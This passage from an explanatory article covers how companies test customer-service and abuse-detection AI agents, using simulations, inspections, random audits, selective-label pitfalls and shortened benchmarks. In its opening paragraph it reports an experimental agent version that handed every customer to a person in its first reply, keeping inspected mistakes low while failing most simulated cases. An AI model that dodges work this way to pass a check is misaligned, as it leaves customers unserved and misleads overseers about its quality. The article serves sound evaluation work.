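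The simulation exposed a flawed agent that would have passed the inspection. One experimental training method produced a version that transferred customers to a person in its first reply. Inspectors confirmed mistakes in 1.9% of its conversations, a slightly lower rate than V5's, because such short conversations left little room for error. But it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

The inspection caught problems that the simulation missed. V0 passed 93% of simulated cases, compared with 79% for the untrained model it came from, but V0 made confirmed mistakes in more of its conversations.

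Keeta also inspects live conversations around the clock. In one conversation, a customer asked about an order and the agent looked up a different one, from another merchant. The agent acknowledged the customer's correction but attached the same wrong order again. Only the full record, which includes tool results, shows that a tool had kept returning the old order. Retraining the model might therefore not have fixed the fault.

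In the live comparison, customers were less satisfied with the first four versions, which served them for about five weeks. V3 had the highest simulation accuracy of the six but trailed GPT-5.4 by 3.1 points. V5 did worse than V3 in the simulation but better with customers.

Across the six versions, the rank correlation with live satisfaction was about 0.37 for simulation accuracy, 0.60 for the inspection results and 0.83 for the two combined. The combined score therefore put the versions in roughly the right order, but it did not predict the size of the gaps well. V1 was 1.7 points behind GPT-5.4 on the combined score and 8.0 points behind in live satisfaction.

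These correlations are imprecise because there were only six versions and few customers left ratings. The published significance tests imply a margin of error of about four points on the live results for V0, V4 and V5, so V1's apparent fall could be due to chance, and V5 is best described as level with GPT-5.4. Jiang and colleagues haven't measured how closely their simulation resembles real conversations. Satisfaction is also an incomplete measure, because a customer may be satisfied with a refund that the rules forbid.

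### Mistakes that leave no trace

The marketplace has a harder problem than Keeta, because its actions can keep it from discovering its mistakes. Once it closes an account, the user can no longer show that they were using it honestly. If the agent clears an abuser, nobody investigates, so the account is recorded as innocent.

Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have come back to court.

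In *Argo-Bench* (2026), Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues show how badly such records can mislead an agent. They simulated a food-delivery platform in New York, so they knew which couriers were stealing orders. The platform's risk software had warned 659 couriers in the first half of the year and removed 203 of them, nearly all thieves. Of the 456 it warned but did not remove, 254 were also thieves.

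An agent using GPT-6 Astra then had to find the thieves in a later group of couriers. Its instructions recommended learning from the platform's past decisions, so it labelled couriers honest if the platform had neither removed them nor confirmed a theft. Its statistical model fitted those labels very well, but the agent caught none of the 78 thieves. With shorter instructions that didn't mention those decisions, GPT-6 Astra checked delivery evidence against the destination buildings and caught 40, without removing any innocent couriers. The instructions differed in other ways too, so the bad labels may not explain the whole gap.

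Retraining on such records can make things worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a case where a decision-maker sees results only for the people it accepts. All of them turn out well, so no result contradicts the model's existing rule, and retraining pushes that rule to its limit.

The remedy is to make some decisions at random. Insurers usually investigate the claims that look most suspicious, and *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) argues that this can stop them from learning what fraud looks like among other claims. The paper proposes choosing claims at random, with a higher chance for suspicious claims but some chance for every claim. In its simulations, random selection appeared to reveal the true pattern of fraud, while the usual method could fail to.

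Suppose the agent now sends warnings on its own, flagging 400 accounts a month and clearing 19,600. The marketplace needs to check random samples of both the flagged and the cleared accounts.

Each month, the marketplace picks 40 of the 400 flagged accounts at random, takes no action against them and watches what they do. After three months it has followed 120 accounts, and 24 of them have turned out to be honest. If the same 20% of all flags are wrong, the agent is flagging about 80 innocent users a month. That is within the limit of 98 for warnings, but with only 120 accounts sampled, the true number could plausibly be from 55 to 112.

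**A random audit of cleared accounts.** Over the same three months, staff fully investigate 1,000 random accounts that the agent cleared, and find that four are abusive. Then:

missed abusers a month = 19,600 × 4/1,000 = about 78

catch rate = 320 ÷ (320 + 78) = about 80%

Without the audit, the marketplace would know only about the abusers the agent had flagged, so the catch rate would look like 100%. Allowing only for chance in the audit, the true rate is probably between 61% and 91%.

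At 12 minutes each, the audits would take about 67 hours a month. In the untouched sample, about 32 of the 40 accounts would go on collecting rewards dishonestly. The marketplace could leave out accounts where it might lose a lot, but its estimate wouldn't cover those. Reviewers can overlook abuse in the audits, and a patient abuser in the untouched sample can behave well for months.

### When to test again

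The marketplace's test results apply to the agent and cases it had at the time, and both change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that providers release new model versions, organisations adjust their prompts and document collections change. Even an apparent improvement is a reason to retest. Some newer models scored lower than older ones on SOP-Bench, and in the experiments in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, additions to a prompt raised some measures and lowered others.

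| What changed | What the marketplace should do |
|---|---|
| The model | Rerun the full test on its own cases, then repeat shadow running and the staged release |
| The prompt | Rerun the full test and compare each kind of mistake, not just the average |
| A tool | Rerun the cases that use the tool, including some in which it fails |
| A rule | Relabel the cases that the rule affects, then rerun the full test |
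| The mix of cases | Draw and label a new random sample |

Staff usually know about the first four changes in advance, but the mix of cases can shift unannounced. Warning signs include a change in how often the agent uses each tool, a rise in successful appeals and more abuse found in the random audits. When a rule changes, Keeta generates a new simulation test from the revised procedure. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet measured how well a deployed version follows a rule that changed after its training.

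### What a shorter retest can show

Frequent retesting takes a long time, so companies look for ways to shorten the tests. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. One run of its 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. The researchers collected 574 runs over 52 days, used the first 287 to develop several ways of shortening the benchmark, and tested these on the other 287.

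The best method chooses each question based on how the agent has done so far. With 300 of the 519 questions, it ranked the runs almost exactly as the full benchmark did (rank correlation 0.992). The team adopted a simpler method, a fixed set of questions spread evenly from easy to hard, which reached 0.981 with 300 questions. Choosing 300 at random gave 0.975. With 100 questions, the fixed set reached 0.930, and its estimate of the full score was off by 2.7 points on average.

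The correlation of 0.992 compares the benchmark only with part of itself and includes no live results, so it isn't strong evidence about the agent. That part contains more than half of the benchmark's questions, so even a random selection correlates highly. At Keeta, simulation accuracy had a rank correlation of only about 0.37 with live satisfaction, and a shorter simulation that reproduced the same ranking perfectly would have predicted satisfaction no better.

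She and Lin also didn't test whether the short version would lead to the same decisions about releasing an agent as the full benchmark. A change that makes the agent one point worse could easily go unnoticed in a test with an average error of 2.7 points. She and Lin recommend running the full benchmark from time to time and selecting the questions again after any major change.

The marketplace could run a short test after every small edit to catch serious failures. Before giving the agent more accounts or allowing it to take more serious actions, the marketplace should check the results from the comparison group and the random audits, because those come from real work.
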